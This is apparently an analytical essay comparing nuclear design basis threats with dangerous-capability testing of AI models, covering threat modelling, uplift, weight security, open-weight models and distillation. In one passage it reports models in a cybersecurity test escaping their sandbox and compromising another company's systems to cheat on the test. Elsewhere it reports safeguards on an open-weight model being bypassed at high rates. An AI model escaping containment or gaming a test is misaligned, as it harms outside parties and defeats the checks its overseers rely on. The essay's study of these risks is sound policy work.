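# Limits of Facility-Based Threat Modeling for Assessing General-Purpose AI

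## Design basis threats and AI capability assessment in brief

A design basis threat (DBT) is an official description of the attackers that a nuclear site must be able to defeat. Governments write DBTs because no site can hold out against everyone. A power company can stop a handful of armed intruders if it spends enough, but it cannot stop an army, so somebody has to decide which attackers it must be able to stop. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, uses DBTs to settle "how much physical protection is enough", in the words of its *Threat Assessment*. The NRC has had DBTs in its regulations since 1979.

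The companies that build the most capable AI models now face a seemingly similar problem. They test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and must decide what level of ability requires further precautions before release. Some people working on this have looked to nuclear security for guidance, since it is one of the few fields with decades of practice in specifying the adversaries it must defend against. Part of that practice carries over to AI, but much of it doesn't, mainly because it was designed to protect physical sites and a model isn't one.

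### The attackers a nuclear site must defeat

The standard definition of a design basis threat (DBT) comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that issues guidance on nuclear security. Its *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) defines a DBT as the attributes and characteristics of potential insiders and outsiders "who might attempt unauthorized removal or sabotage", and against whom the operator, the organisation that runs the site, designs and evaluates its physical protection. An insider is anyone with authorized access who might commit the act or help with it, such as a guard or a maintenance contractor. Outsiders are mostly terrorists and other criminals, according to the IAEA's *Design Basis Threat (DBT)*. The agency's model DBT has blanks for the number of attackers,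 their funding, their weapons and explosives, their skill with malicious software, their willingness to die, and the insiders who help them.

The definition covers only two acts. Unauthorized removal mainly means theft of nuclear material. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, explain that theft matters so much because the material is the main obstacle for a non-state group, which might be able to build a crude nuclear device from public information. The material is kept in heavily guarded buildings, and even small amounts require the strictest protection. The top international category begins at two kilograms of plutonium, or five kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more.

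Sabotage, by contrast, doesn't require the attacker to carry anything away. Someone who disables a power plant's safety systems could release radiation far beyond its perimeter, and Lackner and Kara cite the 1986 Chernobyl accident to show the harm such a release can do. Other actions an attacker might take, such as stealing site plans or bribing a guard, are included in a DBT as means to one of these two ends.

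Three related terms are easy to confuse with the DBT. A threat assessment is the wider study from which the state draws the DBT. Police, intelligence services and regulators pool what they know about credible adversaries, including their aims and capabilities. A representative threat statement describes attackers in less detail and is not tailored to any one facility. A regulator uses it to write rules for a whole category of material or sites, such as strong radioactive sources wherever they are stored. A beyond-design-basis threat is an attacker stronger than those the DBT describes. The operator may still have to help respond to such an attacker, but the state takes the main responsibility.

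### Testing a model for dangerous abilities

A general-purpose AI model is a system like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, which can answer questions, write software and carry out computer tasks in almost any field. This breadth makes it hard to assess, because a model that can help a biology student with a failed experiment can perhaps also help someone else with a dangerous one.

In a capability assessment, the developer (the organisation that trains and releases the model) or an outside body such as the UK's AI Security Institute tests whether the model can do specified dangerous things or help someone do them. NIST, the US standards agency, lists the kinds of misuse at issue in its draft guidance, including offensive cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Before testing, developers usually work out with experts in the field how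 the harm might come about. This step is called threat modelling, and developers base the tests on it.

The tests vary widely in the resources they require. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes how they fit together. The least demanding test compares a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions, the developer can often stop there. If it does not, the assessors look at bottlenecks, the steps at which experts expect an attacker to fail. For example, if the experts think most novices would fail at laboratory technique, the assessors test whether the model can get a novice through a laboratory procedure. If they can find no bottleneck that would still stop an attacker who has the model, they may simulate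 a long stretch of the attack by having novices attempt the sequence of steps, some with the model and some without, and comparing how many succeed. In practice, developers often mix these tests or run them in parallel.

A capability threshold connects test results to action by setting a level of model ability at which extra precautions are required. Fixing that level in advance matters because a company with a finished model and a launch date has an interest in finding the results reassuring. Developers publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, policies that state which capabilities they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. METR, a research organisation that proposed such policies in 2023, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contained capability thresholds, and all twelve described measures to prevent misuse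 of a released model.

In the version that METR compared, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. A model that reached this threshold needed stronger protection against both misuse and theft. OpenAI had two levels: "High", which required adequate safeguards before the company released the model, and "Critical", which required them during development, whether or not the company planned a release.

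The "help" in Anthropic's threshold is usually measured by uplift, which is how much a model improves an actor's chance of causing a harm compared with what the actor could do without it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a study in which people without expertise tried to write a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of success of those with only the internet. (If one in ten had succeeded with the internet alone, that would mean about one in three with the model.) However, when 153 participants had to carry out a multistage procedure in a laboratory trial, AI had no significant effect on whether they completed it. That trial used models from the middle of 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones. Still, the two results show why a statement that a model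 "gives uplift" is incomplete without the task and the alternative to which the model is being compared.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. If a user asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen, the model may refuse because its developer trained it to, or a separate filter on the developer's servers may block the answer before the user sees it. Developers can also check who holds an account before allowing access to sensitive functions, or remove some hazardous information from the model's training data.

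How well any of this works depends on who holds the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds them can run and alter the model. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* points out that although the files can run to terabytes, someone with unthrottled access could copy them trivially. In a 2024 report on protecting weights, the US research organisation RAND warned that a thief would gain a nearly unrestrained ability to abuse the model. A group that stole the files could run them on rented computers without the filters and account checks on the developer's servers, and could retrain the model until it no longer refused requests.

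The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online for anyone to download, so nobody needs to steal them. Much of the appeal is that a student can run such a model on a university machine and adapt it to a research project. Lackner and Kara warn that a malicious user, who can download the same files, can easily disable the safeguards. Assessors need to know what the model can do once somebody has removed its refusals, so testing what it will do with them in place is of limited use.

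### Why AI assessors look to the nuclear method

A RAND study examined seven American security regimes, including those of the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, for lessons on securing the companies that build frontier models, the most capable ones of their time. Such lessons transfer fairly directly, since an AI company has buildings, staff and secrets that outsiders want. The design basis threat (DBT) is also attractive for testing the models themselves, because an assessment of what a model can do for an attacker needs to specify the attacker.

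The published thresholds already do this roughly. Besides the threshold for people with basic technical backgrounds, Anthropic had another for moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Google DeepMind wrote of "low to medium resourced actors". OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry concerned novices with a basic relevant technical background, and OpenAI compared the help they would get with what tools available in 2021 offered. One model could pass the threshold for some of these actors and fall well short of it for others. CSIS gives the example of uranium enrichment. A model may explain the process well, but it does not supply centrifuges or uranium, so the explanation is worth little to an individual and possibly a lot to a government with an industrial base.

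The choice of attacker can therefore determine the result before anyone runs a test. For chemical weapons, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) excludes people with no relevant skill, on the ground that they would fail at some stage however good the advice. It also excludes people of medium and high skill, because they could plan or carry out an attack anyway, and counting them would mix up their own expertise with the model's contribution. These exclusions make sense if the aim is to find out whether a model creates new attackers. They would be wrong for anyone more worried about a skilled group becoming faster or more ambitious, which is why some developers have thresholds for state programmes and experts.

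A set of adversary assumptions is a written statement of who is assumed to misuse a model, and with what skills, money, time and access. A DBT is the most developed document of this kind in any civilian industry that AI assessors are likely to look at, and its categories resemble the ones they are starting to use. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes six attributes for describing those who might misuse AI: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Most of these are similar to categories in the IAEA's model DBT.

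*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one developer's promise to map the most likely and consequential combinations of actors, attack pathways, bottlenecks and harms. It credits the developer for naming these components but scores the precision of its method at only 25 per cent, partly because the policy does not specify how the company would show that its map was good enough.

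A list of human attackers leaves out attacks by the model itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) separates uplift in cyberattacks, where a person attacks with the model's help, from autonomy, where the model carries out the attack from reconnaissance to final objective. Autonomous attacks are no longer hypothetical. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to get information that helped them cheat on the test. No outside attacker had told them to do this. Capability assessments have to cover such cases too, so the definition above includes both what a model can do and what it can help someone do.

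Even when the attacker is human, a DBT is used to find out whether an asset is safe from the attacker, while a capability assessment is used to find out what the attacker gains from the asset. The difference is clearest where the two fields overlap. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, where Lackner works, brought nuclear security experts and AI developers together to discuss whether AI could help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a facility, the same two acts that a DBT covers. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) reports the results. Suppose the operator of a plutonium store and an AI developer both consider the same six attackers, who have a van, some money and a bribed guard. The operator needs to know whether the attackers could get in and out before armed help arrives. The developer needs to know how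 much the model would improve their plan, without knowing which store they have in mind.

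## How a design basis threat is written and what passing it shows

A state that follows the IAEA's 2021 guide begins by assessing the threats to nuclear sites and material across the country. It then completes five tasks to turn this assessment into a DBT for a particular site. The operator receives the DBT, works out how the attackers it describes might attempt theft or sabotage, and must show that its guards, walls and alarms would stop them.

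### Assessing the threat

No single agency knows enough to write the assessment. According to the IAEA's *Development, Use and Maintenance of the Design Basis Threat* (2009), which the 2021 guide replaced, intelligence services are good at collecting and judging information about adversaries but may know little about nuclear sites. The regulator knows the sites but may have no experience of intelligence work. The IAEA therefore wants both involved, along with the police, the armed forces, the interior and foreign ministries, and computer security centres.

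Together they collect reports of past incidents, intelligence, customs and police records, and operators' observations from their own sites. They also look at attacks on other critical infrastructure, because a group that has broken into a chemical plant might try a nuclear one. The IAEA asks them to include credible capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. Analysts are supposed to consider each source's technical knowledge as well as its honesty, since an honest informant who knows nothing about computers may be wrong about a group's hacking skills.

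The guide lists twenty attributes to consider for each threat, including motive, persistence, numbers, weapons, transport, planning skill, funding and local sympathisers. Analysts can leave gaps where they have no data. They don't write attack scenarios at this stage, because the assessment is meant only to establish who the attackers might be and what they can do. The IAEA warns that intelligence is limited and threats change, so a security system designed only for the threats known today may fail against later ones.

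### The five tasks

To turn the assessment into a DBT, officials first screen the adversaries it lists. They identify the targets where an attack could have radiological consequences that the state defines as unacceptable, then ask which adversaries could carry out such an attack. They may drop those who could not. For the rest, they ask whether the adversary has a motive or an intention to do it.

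Officials must ignore existing security measures when they judge what an adversary can do. Suppose the state leaves a group with hand tools out of the DBT because the fence would stop it. The operator might then take the fence down to save on maintenance, since no attacker in the DBT requires it, and the group could walk in. The IAEA calls its rule deliberately conservative and gives this kind of removal as the reason. In practice the rule keeps most adversaries in, and the 2009 guide expected only those with the lowest capabilities to be excluded for lack of capability.

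The IAEA is also wary of excluding a highly capable group because it seems to lack a motive. Officials should ask whether the group's known aims really conflict with such an attack, and how good their information about those aims is. For example, a well-armed smuggling gang that has never shown any interest in nuclear material might still try to steal plutonium if it thought it could sell it.

Whenever officials exclude an adversary, they must record why. Suppose a state leaves out an armed group because it has only ever robbed banks, and two years later the police find plans of a nuclear site in a member's flat. Anyone who checks the record will see that the group was excluded only because it seemed to have no motive to attack a nuclear site, and that this reason no longer holds. Without the record, officials might not know that their predecessors had considered the group. The IAEA noted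 in 2009 that information about excluded threats may itself be sensitive. An attacker could use it to learn what a site has not prepared for.

Officials next sort the remaining adversaries into types and describe the attributes of each. They may label the types "terrorists" or "criminals" for convenience, but the attributes define them. Each description must be a credible combination of attributes that could occur together in a real adversary. According to the 2009 guide, combining the largest numbers from one group, the explosives of another and the patience of a third to cover every possible attacker may produce an unrealistic adversary, and some of its traits may be incompatible. For instance, forty armed people are unlikely to keep a plan as secret as two employees could. The state would then be making operators pay for protection against attackers who could not exist, and the extra cost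 might be impossible to sustain.

Officials then adjust the description for policy. They may raise the assumed capabilities because the data are poor, because they expect the threat to grow, or because it seems prudent to include something they have no intelligence on. They may lower them after weighing the cost of protecting the facility against its benefits and against what the state spends to protect explosives, chemicals or biological agents that could do similar harm. They may also consider the confidence of the public and of neighbouring countries. Two governments with identical intelligence could therefore follow the guide correctly and arrive at different DBTs. In 2009 the IAEA added that concerns about cost should not lead anyone to understate the threat, although they could affect whether the operator or the state has to counter it.

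Tailoring fits the description to the site. A plutonium store beside a navigable river may need attackers with boats, while one in the mountains probably doesn't. The IAEA also mentions design features, operating practices and local threats as factors in tailoring. To finalise the DBT, officials invite comments from other authorities and affected parties. Operators can explain what a proposed change would cost or how it would affect safety, but the authority the state has put in charge decides what the DBT includes.

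### A model DBT for an invented site

The IAEA's model DBT is a form with one column for armed attackers and another for unarmed ones. Here it is filled in for an invented plutonium store at a riverside research institute. All entries are made up, and a real DBT would be more precise.

| Attribute | Armed attackers | Unarmed attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Yes | Yes |
| Sabotage | Yes | No |
| Number | Six | Two |
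| Funding | Low | Low |
| Insider support | Passive, non-violent | Active, non-violent |
| Tactics | Stealth, then force | Stealth |
| Planning skills | Know the layout; can stage a diversion | Know the layout |
| Willing to kill | Yes | No |
| Willing to die | No | No |
| Pathway | Road or water | Road |
| Weapons | Semi-automatic weapons, side arms | Not applicable |
| Explosives | Small hand-carried charges | None |
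| Tools | Power tools, hand tools | Tools available on site |
| Technical skills | Disabling communications lines | Operating site equipment |
| Contributing insider | Security guard | Material handler |
| Software tools | Standard | Standard |
| Computer expertise | Tricking staff into revealing passwords | Knowledge of the stock-keeping system |
| Hardware tools | Mobile phones | Computer |
| Influence over suppliers | No | No |
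| Persistence | One attack | Long term |

The armed column describes a raid helped by a guard who has told the group about patrols. The unarmed column describes a theft by an insider who handles the material, takes out a little at a time and alters the records. Under a note to the IAEA's form, a state can record this difference by specifying how much material the attackers take and whether they take it all at once.

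If an official merged the columns, they would describe six armed people who return quietly every week, and preparing for that threat would do little for the site. Separate columns make it clear that the site needs both guards who can deal with the raid and stock checks that can detect the missing grams.

### From attackers to attack scenarios

The operator works with the regulator to develop attack scenarios, which the DBT does not specify, by combining the attributes in the DBT with the layout of the site. The IAEA wants the scenarios to cover all credible combinations, including insiders who help outsiders and computer attacks that accompany physical ones. It considers a computer attack alone very unlikely to be enough to remove material, but such an attack could disable the alarms for intruders.

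Each scenario specifies the attackers' likely route, how long each barrier would delay them, and the probability that sensors or staff would detect them. Suppose the six armed attackers need fifteen minutes in all: one to cut the fence, one to cross the yard, four to get through the outer door, six to open the vault, and three to load the van and leave. If the fence alarm sounds as they start cutting and armed help takes ten minutes to arrive, the responders have five minutes to spare. Now suppose the guard has told the attackers which stretch of the fence has a faulty sensor, so the first alarm sounds when they start opening the vault. Only nine minutes of the attack remain, and the responders arrive a minute too late.

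Arriving in time isn't enough if the attackers then win the fight. Training slides from the U.S. Department of Energy (2014) therefore measure the effectiveness of a site's protection as a product:

P(E) = P(I) × P(N)

P(I), the probability of interruption, is the chance that the response force arrives in time to stop the attackers. P(N), the probability of neutralisation, is the chance that the force then defeats them. If the responders have a 90 per cent chance of arriving in time and an 80 per cent chance of winning once there, the site has a 72 per cent chance of defeating the attack. In the training course chapter *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, analysts calculate both probabilities against the required DBT. The attackers' tools affect P(I) by determining how long the barriers hold, and their numbers and weapons affect P(N).

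According to other slides from the U.S. Department of Energy, analysts first assemble libraries of data, then study the paths through the site, and then study complete scenarios. They usually rate the whole site by its weakest path, because attackers who know the site would choose that path.

These calculations depend on assumptions that an insider can invalidate. If three sensors along a path each have a 50 per cent chance of raising the alarm in time, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. If all three report through one cable and an insider cuts it, the chance is zero. A scenario with an insider therefore needs its own calculation.

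The operator describes its design in a security plan. The regulator evaluates the plan and, where national law requires approval, must approve it before the site can operate. In the United States, guards also face mock attackers in force-on-force exercises. The IAEA's *Nuclear security assessment methodologies for regulated facilities* (2019) gives the purpose of the whole process as assurance that protection is effective against the threat the state has defined.

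### Representative threat statements

All this takes money and expertise on both sides, and many sites don't warrant it. A hospital with a strong radioactive source has no department that could model an armed raid. For such sites, a state can use a representative threat statement, which the IAEA describes as the product of a similar but less rigorous process that often involves fewer organisations. Officials still screen adversaries, collate their attributes and adjust for policy, but they skip the tailoring.

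The regulator also does the work that an operator would do with a DBT. It devises the attack scenarios, decides which measures would counter them, and puts those measures into its rules. Every hospital with a source of that category might then have to install a certain kind of lock and alarm. The regulator doesn't share the threat information with the hospitals, which don't need to know which attackers it had in mind.

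A site that passes against a DBT has shown that the protection in its own building should defeat the described attackers, but a hospital that complies with rules based on a representative threat statement has shown that it installed what the regulator asked for. Whether those measures would stop an attack depends on how closely the hospital resembles the one the regulator had in mind. If its radioactive source is next to an unguarded loading bay, full compliance may not help much.

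States can mix the two methods. The IAEA recommends that they consider a DBT for theft of the most strictly protected category of nuclear material and for sabotage that could have high radiological consequences. It also suggests considering one for less dangerous targets when someone is known to intend an attack, when a highly capable group has unknown intentions, or when the assessment is too uncertain. A DBT is the more detailed description, and the IAEA appears to suggest it for uncertain cases because the extra analysis gives greater assurance and officials can allow for what they don't know by assuming a stronger attacker.

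The NRC treats research reactors much like the hospital example. Its *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that introduced the current American rule, kept these reactors exempt from the DBTs because the agency judged their risk to be relatively low. The agency instead required access controls and ways to detect intruders.

### A public rule with restricted details

The IAEA regards a DBT as sensitive information because it would help anyone planning an attack. But in the United States, the NRC makes rules in public and must let people comment on them, so it divides the DBT between a published regulation and restricted documents.

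The regulation, eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, is public. It contains one DBT for radiological sabotage, which generally applies to power reactors and to fuel plants with large quantities of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and another for theft, which applies to those fuel plants. The attackers in both are well trained, "willing to kill or be killed", and may have knowledgeable help from inside. They have hand-held automatic weapons with silencers, hand-carried explosives, and vehicles for land and water. They can attack in one group or several, through one entrance or many. The regulation also lists vehicle bombs, insiders and computer attacks. It doesn't specify the number of attackers, the size of the bombs or the exact weapons.

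The more specific details are in adversary characteristics documents, which the NRC bases largely on intelligence. Only people with clearance and a need to know can see them. During the 2007 rulemaking, those with access included the nuclear industry's trade association and two states, New Jersey and Illinois. The documents are secret because a group that knew a reactor had prepared for six attackers could bring ten.

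Only the published rule legally binds operators. The NRC treats the restricted documents as guidance on how to comply, so it can change them without a new public rulemaking as long as they stay within the rule's wording. The NRC also loosened that wording, changing "up to and including" hand-held automatic weapons to "including", to give itself more flexibility in defining the range of weapons attackers are assumed to have.

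Some members of the public called the arrangement secret rulemaking. The industry also objected, because details in the restricted documents determine what operators have to build, and it asked the NRC to make those documents part of the rule. The NRC replied that this could lead to their disclosure. It also argued that people could comment usefully on how many attackers a site should prepare for without knowing the current number, and that many had done so. It agreed, however, to document its reasons for future changes to the restricted documents.

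The NRC's legal case may well be sound, but the critics had a point about how little outsiders can learn. Readers of § 73.1 know that a reactor must be able to stop several armed groups at once. They can't tell whether that means five people or fifty, so they can't judge how much passing the test shows.

American practice also departs from the IAEA's procedure in that the NRC does not tailor the DBT to each site. When a commenter asked for that, the agency answered that comparable facilities should face the same threat and that operators account for local conditions in their security plans. The NRC explains elsewhere that each operator develops a strategy for its own site, which the agency reviews and approves.

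The other difference is that the NRC accepts that it may not legally consider economic factors when it decides what level of protection is adequate. It can consider them later, when it works out in the restricted documents how operators should comply. It sets the DBT at the largest adversary it believes a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against. Critics have long objected to what this standard leaves out, notably attacks from the air.

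The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed in June to replace many detailed requirements with general performance standards. For example, reactors currently need at least ten armed responders, and the proposal would let operators determine the number needed to meet the DBT. It would also replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance". The NRC's commissioners had decided in 2016 that the two terms meant the same in practice and that nobody should apply security rules with a "zero risk" mentality.

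The DBT would remain the standard. Operators who chose the new approach would look for "achievable target sets". Roughly, these are combinations of equipment that the DBT attackers could disable and whose loss would lead to a radioactive release above set limits that staff could not prevent in time. If a reactor had none, even assuming no help from guards or emergency action by staff, the NRC would exempt it from most of its main physical protection rule. Whether a reactor needs an armed force at all could then depend on how strong the attackers are assumed to be. Comments closed on 27 July, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed 12 January 2027 as the date for the final rule.

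### What follows from a pass

Neither the IAEA nor the NRC writes the argument behind a DBT in symbols. The following is a reconstruction, meant to make its assumptions easier to see. Let F be a facility, including its walls, alarms and guards. Let D be the threat described in its DBT, and let S(D, F) be the set of credible scenarios in which attackers of that description attack that facility. Then:

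**The protection of F is adequate if, for every scenario s in S(D, F), the probability that F defeats s is at least p.**

Here p stands for the required level of assurance. American rules express it in words ("high assurance") and don't give a number.

A site must pass every scenario. If it almost always defeats the attackers in nine scenarios but does so only a third of the time in the tenth, it fails despite its high average, because sensible attackers would choose the tenth. The NRC applied this reasoning in 2007 when it clarified that operators must prepare for both a single group of attackers and several smaller ones, so a strategy that works against only one of these does not comply.

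Suppose the plutonium store passes with p at 90 per cent. If six attackers of the kind described came, the store would then have at least a 90 per cent chance of defeating them. Passing doesn't show how likely they are to come, or what would happen if there were ten. The conclusion also depends on how well D was chosen. A DBT is a standard to build to, which officials derive from what they know and then adjust. The IAEA said explicitly in 2009 that it is not meant as a statement about actual, prevailing threats.

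The argument also depends on five assumptions. A plutonium store meets them well enough for the method to be useful, but it is much less clear that a general-purpose AI model does.

**A fixed facility.** The fifteen minutes in the example depend on a particular fence, yard and vault. If the institute adds a loading bay next to the vault, it may create an eight-minute route, and the old result would no longer apply. The IAEA therefore treats changes such as a new type of facility or more highly enriched material as possible grounds for reviewing the DBT. Between such changes, the operator can assume that it is still protecting the facility it tested.

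**Officials must be able to describe the attackers** in terms that determine what they can do. If a design basis threat specifies six people with power tools, engineers can time how long a wall would hold against them. Officials don't need to know the true number, and can assume eight if they are unsure whether it is five or seven. But they have to settle on some description, and the attackers' abilities have to stay within it during the attack.

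Screening starts from a short list of unacceptable harms, each the theft or sabotage of a particular target. The operator can leave out any attack that would not end in one of them. If the list were open-ended, an operator could defeat every scenario it had thought of and still have little idea how many it had missed.

A DBT depends on the threat changing slowly. An operator needs time to build a vault and train guards, and the DBT has to remain roughly right until they are ready, and preferably for some time after. States review their DBTs periodically and leave a margin for the threat to grow. For new facilities, the IAEA suggests considering protection against stronger attackers than the current assessment indicates, because improvements cost more once a site is running.

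**Responsibility above the DBT.** An operator can stop at D because the state takes the main responsibility for stronger attackers. The 2009 guide set a second, higher line at the greatest threat against which the state would reasonably ensure protection. Above that line, nobody plans specific defences, and the site has only whatever protection its existing measures happen to provide. Between the two lines, police or soldiers are supposed to make up for what the guards lack. Without them, the DBT would mark only where the operator's preparations end.

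## A facility has a boundary and a capability does not

The six attackers at the plutonium store can do no harm until they get past the fence. They may have spent months buying tools and bribing the guard, but the operator does not need to know about this, because every route to the plutonium crosses the site. A design basis threat (DBT) therefore lets an operator concentrate on one place and ignore most of what happens elsewhere.

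People who misuse an AI model can usually get access to it without breaking in. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in August 2026. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes security fixes some time before they reach users. GLM-5.3 used those fixes to identify the flaws and write programs that exploited them in six recent releases of Firefox, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Anyone who opened a web page containing such a program could have lost their saved passwords and the files on their computer.

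A real attacker who did this would have no contact with Z.ai. The company would lose nothing and would probably never find out. The victims would be Firefox users, who have no connection with Z.ai, and Mozilla could protect them better than Z.ai could, by delivering its fixes sooner. Sabotage of a reactor also hurts people outside the site, but the harm comes through the reactor, so the operator protects them by protecting the reactor.

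### Custody matters more than buildings

A DBT can apply to more than buildings. The IAEA allows states to write one for the transport of spent nuclear fuel, which has no fixed location. It also tells them to consider attacks that don't require the attacker to enter a site, including remote cyberattacks, malicious software that arrives through a supplier, and attacks from a distance with drones, missiles or directed energy weapons.

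In all these cases, somebody still holds the thing under attack. The carrier knows which lorry has the fuel and which road it is on, and can add an escort. The hacker has to reach particular computers, such as the ones that run the alarms or keep the stock records, and the operator can disconnect them from the internet. A drone has to hit something on the site, and the operator can put a roof over it. So a DBT needs an identifiable target in somebody's custody and an attack that has to reach that target, but it doesn't need a fixed location.

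A model that runs only on its developer's servers partly meets this condition. A user who tricks it into helping with a weapon is attacking something the developer holds and can strengthen. One could call that user an insider, since the IAEA's insiders also have authorized access. But a nuclear site's operator knows its employees by name and checks their backgrounds before letting them in. A popular AI service depends on admitting millions of customers whom nobody at the company has met, so a developer that treated them all as potential insiders would have to treat ordinary use as an attack.

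### How a capability spreads

A dangerous capability can reach a malicious user through a public service, downloadable weights, distillation or the independent work of another developer. Thieves can also steal the weights, and locks and guards help prevent this much as they do at a nuclear site.

A developer that offers a model as a service keeps the weights, so it can filter answers, ask users for identification and close accounts. It can also limit access to very few people, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it calls the first model able to build sophisticated software exploits from start to finish by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the model to trusted defenders in a programme called Project Glasswing, and that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in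 critical software. A perimeter can work here, but it shuts out nearly everyone with a legitimate use for the model. It is less effective around a service open to the public, because a request from an attacker can look just like one from a student.

A developer that has put a model's weights online has no perimeter to guard, because it can't see who runs the model or stop them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, an earlier version of Z.ai's model, refused none of the tasks involving offensive hacking or risky biology. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, and the same techniques all failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic ran these tests and competes with Z.ai, so the comparison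 calls for some caution. In any case, better refusals in GLM-5.3 would mainly have delayed attackers who didn't know how to remove them with further training.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. A hundred thousand worked solutions to programming problems, for instance, can teach the weaker model a good deal about how the stronger one solves them. This requires no break-in or theft of the weights, because the distiller needs only the answers, which the stronger model's developer sells. That developer can limit how many questions each customer asks and look for suspicious patterns, but a distiller can spread the questions over many accounts, each of which may look ordinary. A perimeter can make distillation slower and more expensive but probably can't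 stop it.

Sources disagree about how much distillation contributes. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted a US official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, cites Kimi K3.1 Pro as evidence against the American view. The Chinese developer Moonshot released this model in October 2026, after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. It still improved so much that the testing firm Artificial Analysis expected the gap between the best open and closed models on its index to shrink from 12 points to 3. Moonshot attributes the gains in the previous version, Kimi K3, to its own changes in architecture. The timing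 of the K3.1 Pro release is some evidence that distillation matters less than Washington believes, but it is not conclusive, because a developer can train on outputs it collected before the defences went up, and outsiders can't see how well the defences worked.

Independent rediscovery requires no contact with the first model. Developers read the same research and train on much the same public text and code, so an ability that appears in one laboratory tends to appear in others. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 arrived within five months of Mythos Preview with strong abilities of the same kind, even though Anthropic had let few people use Mythos Preview. Outsiders can't tell how much Z.ai relied on distillation from other models and how much on its own work, but neither would have required anyone to get past Anthropic's restrictions.

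Guarding one AI model does not stop other developers from building another with the same capability. Guarding a plutonium store does not stop another country from making plutonium either, but making it requires a reactor and a reprocessing plant. Most countries and all known terrorist groups lack these, so guarding the existing stocks keeps plutonium away from nearly everyone else. Guarding an existing AI model only delays the spread of its capabilities. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that this delay was already over. Uren read a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as a sign that the agencies no longer thought anyone could limit powerful hacking abilities to benign users.

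### How far open-weight models trail

Whether Uren is right depends on how soon a comparable model appears outside the perimeter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind publicly available closed models. Raschka measures the lag as the number of days since a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

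In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity, the only area the estimate covers (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists a score of 160 for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and its GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April, and the leading closed models had since reached 171. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

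Much of the difference between the two estimates probably comes from their different subjects. When Epoch AI used its own general index in May, it found that open models had lagged by an average of four months since January, which is much closer to Raschka's figure. The lag also varies between narrower skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months at interpreting photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

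The dates explain some of the rest. When Epoch AI published its estimate on 16 October, GLM-5.3 was about two months old and Moonshot was a week away from launching Kimi K3.1 Pro. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, though the model hadn't changed. Measured from GPT-5.5 in April, GLM-5.3 was only about four months behind on the day of its release.

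That agrees fairly well with *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

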